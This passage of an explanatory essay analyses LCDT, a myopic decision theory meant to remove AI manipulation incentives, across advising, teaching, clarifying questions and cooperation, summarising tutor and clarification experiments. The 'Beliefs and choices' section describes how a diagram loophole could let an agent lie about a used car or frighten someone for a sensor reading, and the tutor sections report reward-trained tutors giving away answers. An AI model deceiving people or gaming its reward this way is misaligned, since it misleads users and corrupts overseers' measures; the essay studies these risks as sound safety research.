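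This rule doesn't need an estimate of how often people will follow advice, but it does need assumptions about how they respond to it. It assumes that a recommendation never pushes people away from the recommended option, that they are at least as ready to follow advice when they would be wrong on their own as when they would be right, and that the algorithm's presence doesn't make their own decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, under these assumptions, the rule gives the best guaranteed improvement.

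### Suggestions that are hard to judge

People also refuse good suggestions because checking them is too much work. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite that would improve the code, but accept a small patch that takes a minute to read. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant that suggests changes one at a time to a user who accepts or rejects them. They call this framework ProSE, short for proposal-based sequential assistance. The chance that the user accepts a proposal is

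P(accept) = σ(κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here ΔV is how much better the proposed state is than the current one, by the user's own standards. The distance d is the size of the change, and g converts that distance into effort. The number ρ is how much the effort puts this user off, and κ is how consistently the user acts on the difference between gain and effort. When gain and effort are equal, the user accepts half the time.

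With κ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and effort equal to the square of the distance, a change worth 9.5 that is six steps away has an effort penalty of 10.8, and the user accepts it about 21% of the time. A change worth 3.5 that is three steps away has a penalty of 2.7, and the user accepts it about 69% of the time. An assistant that considers only value will propose the first change, much as the compliance adviser recommends treatment A.

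The assistant doesn't start out knowing ρ, but it can learn about it from the user's answers. Zhu and colleagues measure how much one answer reveals about ρ with a standard statistical quantity called Fisher information. In this model it equals

κ² · g(d)² · p · (1 − p)

where p is the chance of acceptance. A very small change reveals little, because it takes so little effort that ρ hardly affects the answer. A huge change also reveals little, because the user is almost certain to reject it. The most informative proposal is somewhere between the two.

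Zhu and colleagues prove that the user is always more likely to reject this proposal than accept it, provided that effort eventually grows much faster than the gain. p(1 − p) is largest when acceptance and rejection are equally likely, but g(d)² is still growing with distance at that point, so a slightly bigger change reveals more. In their illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals the distance and the effort is the distance squared. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change at distance 2. The most informative change is at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts about 17% of the time.

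An assistant that always tries to get its next proposal accepted will therefore miss chances to learn. Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it calculates what it would learn from a yes or a no, and what it would then propose.

They tested it on simulated users whose answers followed the formula. In the main task, a short corridor leads to four branches, and each user secretly wants to reach the end of one of them. The assistant has five proposals. The table shows the results over 200 trials when judging a proposal takes a lot of effort.

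| Assistant | Users who reached their goal | Average value to the user of the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that looks two proposals ahead | 51.5% | 5.62 |
| Looks one ahead, learns each user's ρ and κ | 21.5% | 2.84 |
| Looks one ahead, assumes a typical ρ and κ | 20.0% | 1.90 |
| Ignores effort and picks the highest expected value | 0% | 1.29 |
| Proposes at random | 9.5% | 3.51 |

The two assistants that looked one proposal ahead kept suggesting the far end of a branch, which users usually rejected even when the branch was right. The planner did better by suggesting closer positions, but only when the effort was high. When Zhu and colleagues reduced ρ from 0.30 to 0.18, the planner did no better than the stronger of those two assistants.

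The planner's success in this task didn't come from planning to learn, since a variant that looked two proposals ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer got 76.5% of users to their goal. To isolate the value of learning, Zhu and colleagues built a second task with only two proposals. The assistant can't ask which of two goals the user wants, but it can use the first proposal to find out. In this task the planner succeeded 81.5% of the time and the variant 55.5%. These simulations show what an assistant gains if users follow the formula, but not whether real people follow it.

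The assistant that ignored effort failed completely because it also ignored the user's right to refuse, valuing each proposal as if the user were certain to accept it. The end of the right branch is worth 9.5 and the end of a wrong one is worth −10.5, so with four branches to choose from, the expected value is −5.5. The assistant therefore stayed with the corridor, where the best position is worth 1.5, and never found out which branch the user wanted. Suggesting a wrong branch carried little risk, because users would almost never have accepted it.

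In these experiments, the random assistant most resembles a severed adviser, which would be indifferent between all proposals. The random assistant did far worse than the planner but better than the assistant that assumed compliance, because users tended to keep its good suggestions and reject its bad ones. A severed adviser would benefit from this only if it broke ties at random.

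## Teaching

People can turn down a bad suggestion, so an adviser that picks at random does limited harm. A pupil has less protection against a badly chosen example, because judging whether it is helpful takes knowledge the pupil doesn't have yet. The teacher therefore has to choose examples that change what the pupil knows. But if a severed teacher's goal is the pupil's score on a later test, it rates all lessons equally, because the test answers are the pupil's decisions, which it treats as fixed.

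### Finding a cut-off

Suppose 100 numbered cards lie face down in a row. The cards up to a certain number are red and the rest are blue, and a learner has to find where the colour changes. There is at least one card of each colour, so the change can come in 99 places.

A teacher who knows that card 50 is the last red one can show the learner the answer by turning over cards 50 and 51. Two cards are enough wherever the change comes. If somebody turns over cards at random, the learner can't be certain until the cards on both sides of the change have come up. With N cards, this takes 2(N + 1)/3 turns on average, or about 67 for a row of 100. After ten random cards, about 16 of the 99 possible places for the change remain. A learner who picks the cards can halve the possibilities each time and needs at most seven cards.

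Suppose the teacher may turn over only two cards, after which the learner guesses among the places that are still possible. A teacher that models the learner expects a correct guess if it shows cards 50 and 51. A severed teacher averages over all 4,950 pairs it might have shown. If its prior gives each pair the same probability, it estimates the chance of a correct guess at about 2%, whichever pair it shows. If turning over cards takes any effort, a severed teacher that is free to do nothing will turn over none.

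### Bayesian teaching

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give a formula for how a helpful teacher chooses examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Here h is the truth the teacher wants to convey, d is a set of examples, and P_learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and α is how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. If α is very large, the teacher always chooses the examples that most raise the learner's belief in h. If α is 0, the teacher chooses at random among true examples.

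In the card game, cards 50 and 51 raise the learner's belief in the right answer to 1. Cards 45 and 55 leave ten possible answers, so they raise it only to 1/10. With α at 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used, the teacher is ten times as likely to show the first pair as the second.

A severed teacher replaces P_learner(h | d) with an average over all the examples it might have shown. That average is the same for every d, so the formula gives every set of examples the same probability. A severed teacher that breaks ties at random behaves exactly like a teacher with α = 0.

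People don't teach this way. Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students rectangles on a screen and asked them to mark points that would help someone else locate each rectangle. When the students marked two points, those inside the rectangle were mostly in its corners, and those outside were nearly all close to its edge. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found that people teaching more complex rules, about which strings of text fit a pattern, choose clusters of examples that can make the rule much easier to learn.

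Learners also rely on teachers to choose this way. In the second half of the experiment, students saw marked points and had to guess the rectangle. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. No teacher had chosen any of the points, so the first group read a meaning into them that wasn't there. A severed teacher's pupils could make the same mistake. A learner who trusts the teacher and sees only card 20, which is red, may conclude that the colour changes just after it.

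### Beliefs and choices

The indifference of a teacher using LCDT depends on how someone has drawn the learner in the causal diagram. LCDT cuts the arrows that lead into decisions, and a belief doesn't look much like a decision, since nobody decides to believe that card 50 is red after seeing it.

Suppose the causal diagram has separate nodes for the learner's belief about the cards and the learner's answer, and only the answer is tagged as a decision. The rule then cuts the arrow from the belief to the answer but leaves the arrow from the teacher's cards to the belief. A teacher whose goal is a correct answer is still indifferent, but one whose goal is a correct belief turns over cards 50 and 51, because the path from the cards to the belief doesn't pass through an agent's decision.

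| How the diagram represents the learner | Teacher's goal is a correct belief | Teacher's goal is a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One decision node for belief and answer together | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Belief as an ordinary state, answer as a decision | Teaches | Indifferent |
| Belief and answer both as ordinary states | Teaches | Teaches |

The learner is the same person in every row. The middle row is a loophole that would let developers build a severed agent that teaches, but it would also let the agent deceive. If an agent's goal is for customers to believe that a used car is sound, it has an agent-free path to that belief even when the brakes don't work. It would still have no reason to lie to get somebody to buy the car, because buying is a decision. Beliefs also have effects that nobody decides on. Fear makes the heart beat faster, so an agent scored on a heart monitor's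 reading could have a reason to tell a frightening lie.

The loophole also creates a measurement problem for developers. They can write a goal about the pupil's beliefs into a diagram, but to check or train the teacher they need to know what the pupil believes, and they usually learn that from the pupil's answers.

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman pointed out that a learned model may represent a large part of the world, including people, vases and conveyor belts, as a single node. He suggested splitting such a node to separate the humans from the rest. The card game shows that developers would also have to decide where to split each human's node.

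*PEARL* (2026) already draws such a line by training AI tutors on a simulated student that separates cognition from decision, which is meant to make the student's learning more realistic. Other models of students have no obvious place for the line. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) compresses the whole conversation into a short numerical description of the student, which the tutor uses to plan. If that description mixes what the student knows with what the student is about to do, tagging it would make a severed tutor indifferent, while leaving it untagged would let the tutor plan through the student's decisions.

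Even with the loophole, a severed teacher would have a serious weakness. Pupils decide whether to pay attention, whether to try an exercise and when to give up. If these decisions are tagged, the teacher could choose the right cards for a pupil who is already watching, but it would have no reason to make the lesson less boring. It would also undervalue asking a pupil to work something out, since this helps only if the pupil decides to try.

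### Tutors trained on simulated results

An agent that treats humans as causally unaffected by its actions could copy a good teacher instead of deciding how to represent the learner. Several recent experiments, mostly with simulated students, compare AI tutors that copy teachers with tutors trained on their effect on students.

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used conversations about maths problems in which crowd workers played the tutor and a language model played the student. At each point in a conversation, they collected several possible tutor messages. One program predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each message, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each message on criteria such as accuracy and not giving away the answer. They weighted the two scores equally and trained a small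 open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the messages with the higher total.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Teaching quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| Llama trained to copy the human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama trained to copy GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama trained to copy GPT-4o, then on the combined score | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Each copy came within 0.02 of its tutor on predicted replies. The copy of GPT-4o nearly matched the original on teaching quality, but the copy of the human tutors was much worse than the humans. Many of the humans' messages were short and just told the student to try again. The copy of these tutors always produced its most likely wording, so it may have lost their better, less common messages, as the imitator of the doctor lost her occasional questions.

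The 0.65 figure probably overstates the benefit of training on results, because the program that predicted the replies also supplied part of the training score. Two university students judged the new tutor's messages more likely to get a correct reply than those of GPT-4o or the human tutors, but their rankings barely agreed. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test the tutor on real students.

They found that the new tutor raised its score mainly by setting smaller tasks. In one conversation, a student works out that a dozen strawberries sell for $60 and calls all of it profit, leaving out the $50 they cost. The human tutor says to remember the cost and try again, and the predicted chance of a correct reply is 0.33. The new tutor asks for $50 divided by 2, and the predicted chance is 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a tutor optimized only for the next reply has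 an incentive to make the steps too easy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, another version of Nam and colleagues' work, warns that the best tutor for a single turn may simply give away the answer.

Looking further ahead doesn't remove this incentive. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, scored whole conversations of up to 16 turns between a small AI tutor and a simulated student. The reward was

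r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

where r_sol is how often the student solves the problem after the conversation. The value of r_ped is 1 if every one of several AI judges approves of the teaching, and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the penalty for a conversation that they reject. The table gives results on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
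|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained to copy conversations that the judges approved | 8.9 points | 36.0% |
| Trained on the student's results alone (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained on results with a penalty (λ = 0.75) | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained on the judges' approval alone | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

The tutor trained on results alone taught the student very little maths. When the simulated student tried the problem again, it could still see the conversation and read the answer from it. As with the lie about a fire, the tutor's goal did not penalise giving away the answer. A severed tutor would have no motive to give away the answer or to teach.

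The tutor trained on approval alone learned to act like a good teacher without regard to the effect on the student. It rarely gave away an answer, but it helped the student less than the untrained model did. The copying tutor also did worse than the untrained model on both measures, although it was better at finding and correcting mistakes in a separate set of tests.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on records of real ones to make them more realistic. They point out that a simulated student that ignores guidance can't show whether a lesson helped. An AI teacher that treats humans as unaffected by its actions sees every pupil as that kind of student. The researchers also trained a chess tutor to give advice that led the simulated student to better moves. Eight competitive players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of the tutor's responses,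 compared with 75.7% for a tutor trained only on example responses. They rated its guidance 3.31 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for the other tutor.

Part of this improvement may have come from other parts of the training, which penalised wrong descriptions of the board and rewarded a particular teaching style. The players judged the advice, but nobody measured whether learners improved. The simulated students may also have been too easy to teach. They found the recommended move 91% of the time after guidance, and Yang and colleagues scored them on reaching that move without checking whether the real player would have found it.

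*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether a tutor developed with simulated students is reliable without first checking the simulations thoroughly. A tutor that treats students as unaffected by its actions ignores how they respond to its teaching. Training on a bad simulation causes a different problem, because the tutor learns from responses that real students wouldn't give.

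### Tests with real pupils

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Only ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one met their standard for testing whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. They conclude that such tutors can teach, but that the benefit depends on how the teaching is structured and how engaged the pupils are.

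*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, a model that Google had tuned for teaching, with a human tutor checking each message before it was sent.

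| Help | Corrected the mistake on the second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next topic than students tutored by humans, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM's advantage over the hints is much more certain.

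The checkers sent 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged. Of their edits, 44% changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience, and 20% changed the tone. LearnLM could explain the maths, but it needed help to tell when a pupil was about to give up. A severed teacher that used the loophole would have the same weakness.

The trial also casts doubt on the simulations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested two versions of LearnLM without human checkers, which raised the simulated student's success rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 points. The conditions were too different for a direct comparison, but a low score with a simulated student doesn't mean that a model can't help real students.

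The best evidence that modelling the pupil helps real people comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Chung, Zhang and colleagues combined a chatbot tutor with a program that picks the next practice problem. According to The Hechinger Report, the program bases its choice on how students answer, how often they revise their code and how good their conversations with the chatbot are. In a five-month course for high-school students, those who got personalised problems did better on the final exam, which they took without AI help, than those who got a fixed sequence. WSB-TV reported an estimate of six to nine months of schooling for the difference, a conversion that Chung called "not a perfect estimate".

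An AI that treats humans as causally unaffected by its actions would have little basis for choosing practice problems for a pupil. Practice works mainly through the pupil's attempts, and the AI would expect the same attempts whichever problem it set.

### How far copying can go

None of these experiments used real pupils to compare a tutor trained to copy good teachers with one trained on pupils' results, so nobody has measured the difference directly. The simulations suggest that a tutor trained to copy another can help pupils about as much as the original, but not much more.

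A severed agent also has to work out what to copy. In the card game, copying a teacher who turned over cards 50 and 51 is useless if the colour now changes after card 72. The agent has to learn that the teacher shows the two cards on either side of the change. The pattern is harder to find with real teachers. *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan, 2025) found that even strong language models of the time struggled to predict what a human tutor would do next. It also found that a tutor's strategy strongly indicates how well the student will do, so these are serious errors for an imitator to make.

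To do better than existing teachers, somebody has to try different lessons and see which work. Developers could do this first, by training a tutor on real pupils' later exam results, and then give a severed agent the goal of copying that tutor. But the agent would also copy any bad habits the training had rewarded, such as frightening pupils into revising.

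## Asking the person what they want

When a request is vague, the person who made it has the missing information, and an assistant can often get it just by asking.

Suppose someone who knows two people called Sam tells an AI to send a file to Sam, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Sending the file to the right Sam is worth 1 and to the wrong one 0. Asking "Which Sam?" subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts the person, who will then give the right name.

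An AI that guesses can expect 0.5. If it asks first, it is certain to pick the right Sam, so it can expect 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking helps only because the person says something they wouldn't otherwise have said and the AI then acts on it.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of a question. Leaving out the earlier conversation, it is

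V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · max_y E[U(y) | a, o] − max_y E[U(y)]

where a is the question, o is the person's reply, y is what the AI finally does and U(y) is how good that is for the person. The first term is the best the AI can expect to do once it has heard the reply, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. For the two Sams, the value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and subtracting the cost of asking leaves 0.4.

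The gain from asking shrinks if the AI already has a good idea of what the person means. If one Sam is the right one with probability 0.9 or more, asking isn't worth the interruption. The gain also shrinks if the person may not reply. With two equally likely Sams and a reply that comes with probability r, asking is worth 0.4 + 0.5r, so it is better than guessing only if r is above 0.2.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score assistants in much the same way in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. An assistant earns 1 point for working out what a simulated user means, loses a little for the text it produces, and loses more for useless questions. They found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in how efficiently they asked questions and when they stopped.

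### Two cuts

An LCDT agent sees no value in asking the question, for two reasons. The person's reply is a decision, so the agent assumes that asking doesn't affect it. The agent's own later choice of a Sam is also a decision, so the agent assumes that asking doesn't affect that either. In the formula, P(o | a) becomes the same for every a, and fixed probabilities for the agent's next move replace the maximum over y.

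The severed agent has an even prior over asking and staying silent. Whether or not it asks, it puts the chance that the file will reach the right Sam at 0.75, the average of 1 for asking and 0.5 for silence. It therefore values asking at 0.65 and silence at 0.75, so it stays silent and has to guess, which is really worth 0.5.

Restoring only one of the two links makes no difference.

| What the agent treats as affected by asking | Value of asking | Value of silence | Choice |
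|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the reply nor its next move | 0.65 | 0.75 | Silence |
| Only its next move | 0.65 | 0.75 | Silence |
| Only the reply | 0.65 | 0.75 | Silence |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.50 | Ask |

In the second row, the agent knows it would send the file to whichever Sam the person named. But it expects the person to give a name half the time, whether or not it asks, so asking still seems to waste 0.1. (This assumes it would use a volunteered name as readily as one it had asked for.) In the third row, it expects the question to produce the right name but doesn't expect the name to change what it does next.

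The softer rule, which lets effects pass through one decision before the agent cuts them, wouldn't help an agent that chooses one move at a time, because the effect of a question has to pass through both the reply and the agent's next move. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, letting effects pass through even one decision makes the agent deceptive in the Iterated Imitation problem. The softer rule would therefore bring back deception without making the agent willing to ask which Sam.

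In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worried that an LCDT agent wouldn't gather background knowledge or think a problem through in stages if it treated its current decision as having no effect on its later moves and its prior was that it would do nothing later. Shimi agreed that this was a fair concern if people wanted the agent to solve problems directly, rather than simulate something that solves them.

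Developers could avoid this second cut by letting the agent choose both steps at once, so that no later decision remains. That would help when the information doesn't come from a person. If the user's calendar shows which Sam they are meeting, and checking it lowers the plan's value by 0.1, the agent values "check the calendar, then send the file" at 0.9 and carries it out. It still won't ask the user, because it treats the reply as fixed.

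### Scoring a question by what follows it

None of the experiments on clarifying questions used a severed agent. The closest ones compare language models trained on a score for a single reply with models trained on what the reply leads to. A single-reply score leaves out the person's response and everything after it, although a judge may still score a question highly for how it sounds.

Developers often train assistants on the judgments of annotators, who read a conversation and pick the better next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this discourages questions, because annotators may choose a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the request unanswered.

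They tested their idea on factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several right answers depending on what the person meant. They first trained three small language models to copy clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then produced several clarifying questions for every query and was trained further to prefer the better ones. In one version, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies ranked the questions. In the other, a program simulated replies from people who meant different things, a second model answered each simulated person, and the question that led to the most right answers was ranked best.

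The table gives each system's score out of 100, which rises as it finds more of the accepted answers and gives fewer wrong ones.

| Model | Answers directly | Copies GPT-4's questions | Also trained on questions judged alone | Also trained on questions judged by the later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

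Judging questions alone raised one model's score by 2.4 points and barely changed the other two models' scores, while judging them by the later answers raised scores by 5.0 to 6.9 points over copying.

However, the simulated people may have been more helpful than real people would be. Asking improved the scores even on queries with only one right answer, perhaps because the simulator already had that answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that stated it, but a reply could still contain a hint that someone typing a factual question into Google usually couldn't give.

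Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. After each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. The reward for a reply m is

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, what follows)]

where R adds a score for success at the task to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Wu and colleagues describe this as estimating the causal effect of a reply on later turns, which is the effect LCDT removes. A severed agent would use the same forecast of what follows for every m, so only the reply's direct contribution to the score, such as its length, would still count.

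In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks what the user needs. A helpfulness judge preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task completion, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The forward-looking reward was much higher for the question.

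Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward in several ways and tested it with simulated users on three tasks. They scored documents by their similarity to an original article, code by whether it passed tests, and maths by whether the final answer was right.

| Assistant | Documents | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Untrained, with an instruction to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
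| Trained to copy high-reward conversations | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| Copying model trained further on the reward | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Trained on comparisons between high- and low-reward replies | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% for the last assistant over the one with the instruction. The absolute improvements were between 1.8 and 4.0 points.

They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with the instruction, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model. Some liked that its questions made them think of things they hadn't considered, but one complained of having to repeat information.

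M R and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of the reply. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. An assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of the hidden details it recovered in its final description.

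When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When M R and colleagues barred it from asking, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. Training had taught it to ask better questions but had not made it better at guessing without replies.

The benefit held in a test with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce six photographs, three with each assistant, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the trained assistant's final images were 0.016 closer to the photograph than images made from people's first requests, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But they read and wrote more, because its questions were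 about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer.

In this study people had a photograph, so they knew exactly what they wanted. M R and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be uncertain or change along the way. An assistant scored on the user's satisfaction could then raise its score by asking leading questions that make the user want something easier to provide, but a severed agent would have no motive to do that.

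The AI also has to use the reply well. *Clarification Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on question answering, finds that the main bottleneck is how well models answer after receiving clarification. In the example of the two Sams, an AI that asks and then ignores the reply earns only 0.4.

### Asking without forecasting the reply

A severed agent can copy a good secretary's questions, just as it can copy a doctor's tact. If the secretary would ask which Sam the person means, the agent asks too. The person does reply, and LCDT lets the agent use the reply in its next decision because by then it is an established fact. The agent works out what the secretary would do after hearing "Sam from accounts" and sends the file to that Sam, so the person gets the full 0.9.

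Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such copying helps considerably. Training on GPT-4's questions produced 41% to 60% of the total improvement over answering directly. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the assistant that copied high-reward conversations beat the untrained one on all three tasks, though it did only slightly better than the one with the instruction.

In both cases, somebody had taken account of the replies before the copying began. GPT-4 had a list of possible answers when it wrote its questions, and Wu and colleagues picked the conversations to copy by looking ahead. A model that imitated ordinary assistants might have learned to rarely ask questions. When Wu and colleagues tested models on ambiguous questions, the untrained Llama asked for clarification 16% of the time and GPT-4o, a much stronger model of that period, 15%. CollabLLM did so 53% of the time, but it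 also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, compared with 10% for the untrained Llama.

Developers could instead give the agent a fixed rule, such as "ask whenever no meaning has a probability of at least 0.9". A severed agent can follow this rule as well as any other agent. It doesn't need to forecast the reply, because whoever chose the threshold already assumed that users will answer. If a user never answers, the agent will keep interrupting them and lose 0.1 each time.

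An AI with a rule for when to ask still has to work out what to ask. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models on simulated consultations in which the user revealed important information only gradually. The number of rounds had almost no correlation with success, but the quality of the questions, measured by how targeted and logically ordered they were, explained 76% of the variation between models.

The instruction in Wu and colleagues' study had this weakness. It accounted for between about a quarter and three-fifths of the last assistant's improvement with simulated users, but real people took about 6% longer with it than without it. One said that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". An assistant can also learn without asking, from which proposals a user rejects, as the assistant with the two-step planner did.

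### When simulated users are too helpful

An agent that predicts people's replies can get them wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in conversations with a customer-service AI and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information up front and showed little real uncertainty. They also rated the service more favourably than people did. In *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates people searching for information, the simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that simulated users are less likely to leave.

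Training with simulated users who always answer makes questions look too valuable. Asking which Sam they mean is worth 0.9 with these users, but if real users reply only 15% of the time, it is worth 0.475 and the assistant would do better to guess.

Making the simulated users less patient doesn't necessarily solve this. M R and colleagues trained one assistant with users who might stop answering at any moment. When they tested it with users of the same kind, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient users.

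In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were more useful for training an assistant when they had learned from real users' messages. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing language model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

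CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing model and still did well with real people, so role-play is sometimes useful. The reward may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues could check the assistant's work against a known solution or original article, while Suh and colleagues relied on language models to judge the conversations.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without simulated users, by scoring single replies to real conversations and ignoring what users would say next. On a benchmark of real requests, it won between 57% and 63% of comparisons against each assistant trained with role-playing users, which were poor predictors of what real users would say. It roughly tied with the assistant whose simulator had learned from real people.

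However, that benchmark scores one reply in a fixed conversation, so it doesn't count any benefit a question brings later. In whole conversations with each of five kinds of simulated user, the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real people scored higher than the one trained on single replies, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

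## Working alongside a person

People who work together often help each other without speaking. If someone is carrying a tray towards the kitchen, a colleague can move a box out of the doorway. An LCDT agent can give this kind of help, because it only has to predict what the person will do.

Suppose one box is in the kitchen doorway and another is in the study doorway, and a robot has time to move only one. The person is heading for the kitchen with probability 0.8 and the study with probability 0.2. Preventing a fall is worth 1, and moving a box subtracts 0.05. A severed robot values clearing the kitchen doorway at 0.75 and the study doorway at 0.15, as an ordinary robot would. The person is looking at the tray, so the boxes don't affect where the person goes. The boxes do affect whether the person trips, which isn't a decision.

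The robot does worse if people choose their route based on what is in the way. Suppose boxes have filled a corridor for months and everyone walks around them. If the robot cleared the corridor, someone would use it with probability 0.9, so clearing is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. But a severed robot whose prior for clearing is 0.05 expects someone to choose the corridor with probability 0.045, whether or not it is clear. It therefore values clearing at 0.045 − 0.05 = −0.005 and leaves the boxes there.

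In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman described a football-playing agent so close to the goal that the goalkeeper must pick a side before seeing the kick. He first thought that LCDT would change where the agent aims. Shimi pointed out that the kick has no causal link to the goalkeeper's choice for LCDT to remove. Over a series of kicks, the goalkeeper would learn from earlier ones, and LCDT would then matter. An LCDT agent would have no reason to kick left three times to set up a surprise on the right, or to establish a routine that a teammate could learn.

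### The burning kite

An action can change what a person is able to do, as well as what they want to do. Byrnes asked how an LCDT agent could treat someone's later decision as independent of its own action when that action changes their options. In Collman's kite example, the agent can either remark on the lovely day or burn a kite that someone is flying. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, but if the agent burns the kite, they can only gesticulate.

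Suppose the agent's prior probability of burning the kite is 10%, and the person is equally likely to choose any of their available options. The agent then assigns a probability of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 to the person flying the kite. LCDT holds this figure constant, so the agent still uses 0.6 when it considers burning the kite, even though burning it would make the true probability 0.

Collman thought that such an agent must either believe its actions do nothing or hold contradictory beliefs about the kite. Holtman found the agent's beliefs weird but not contradictory. In his reading, the agent models the person as a mime who makes the right gestures to steer an invisible kite and may hold a rope with nothing on the end. He thought the right kind of distortion could suppress dangerous incentives while leaving an agent fairly good at its job. Hubinger was willing to accept the strange beliefs,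 since an agent that simulates HCH doesn't need to change anyone's options.

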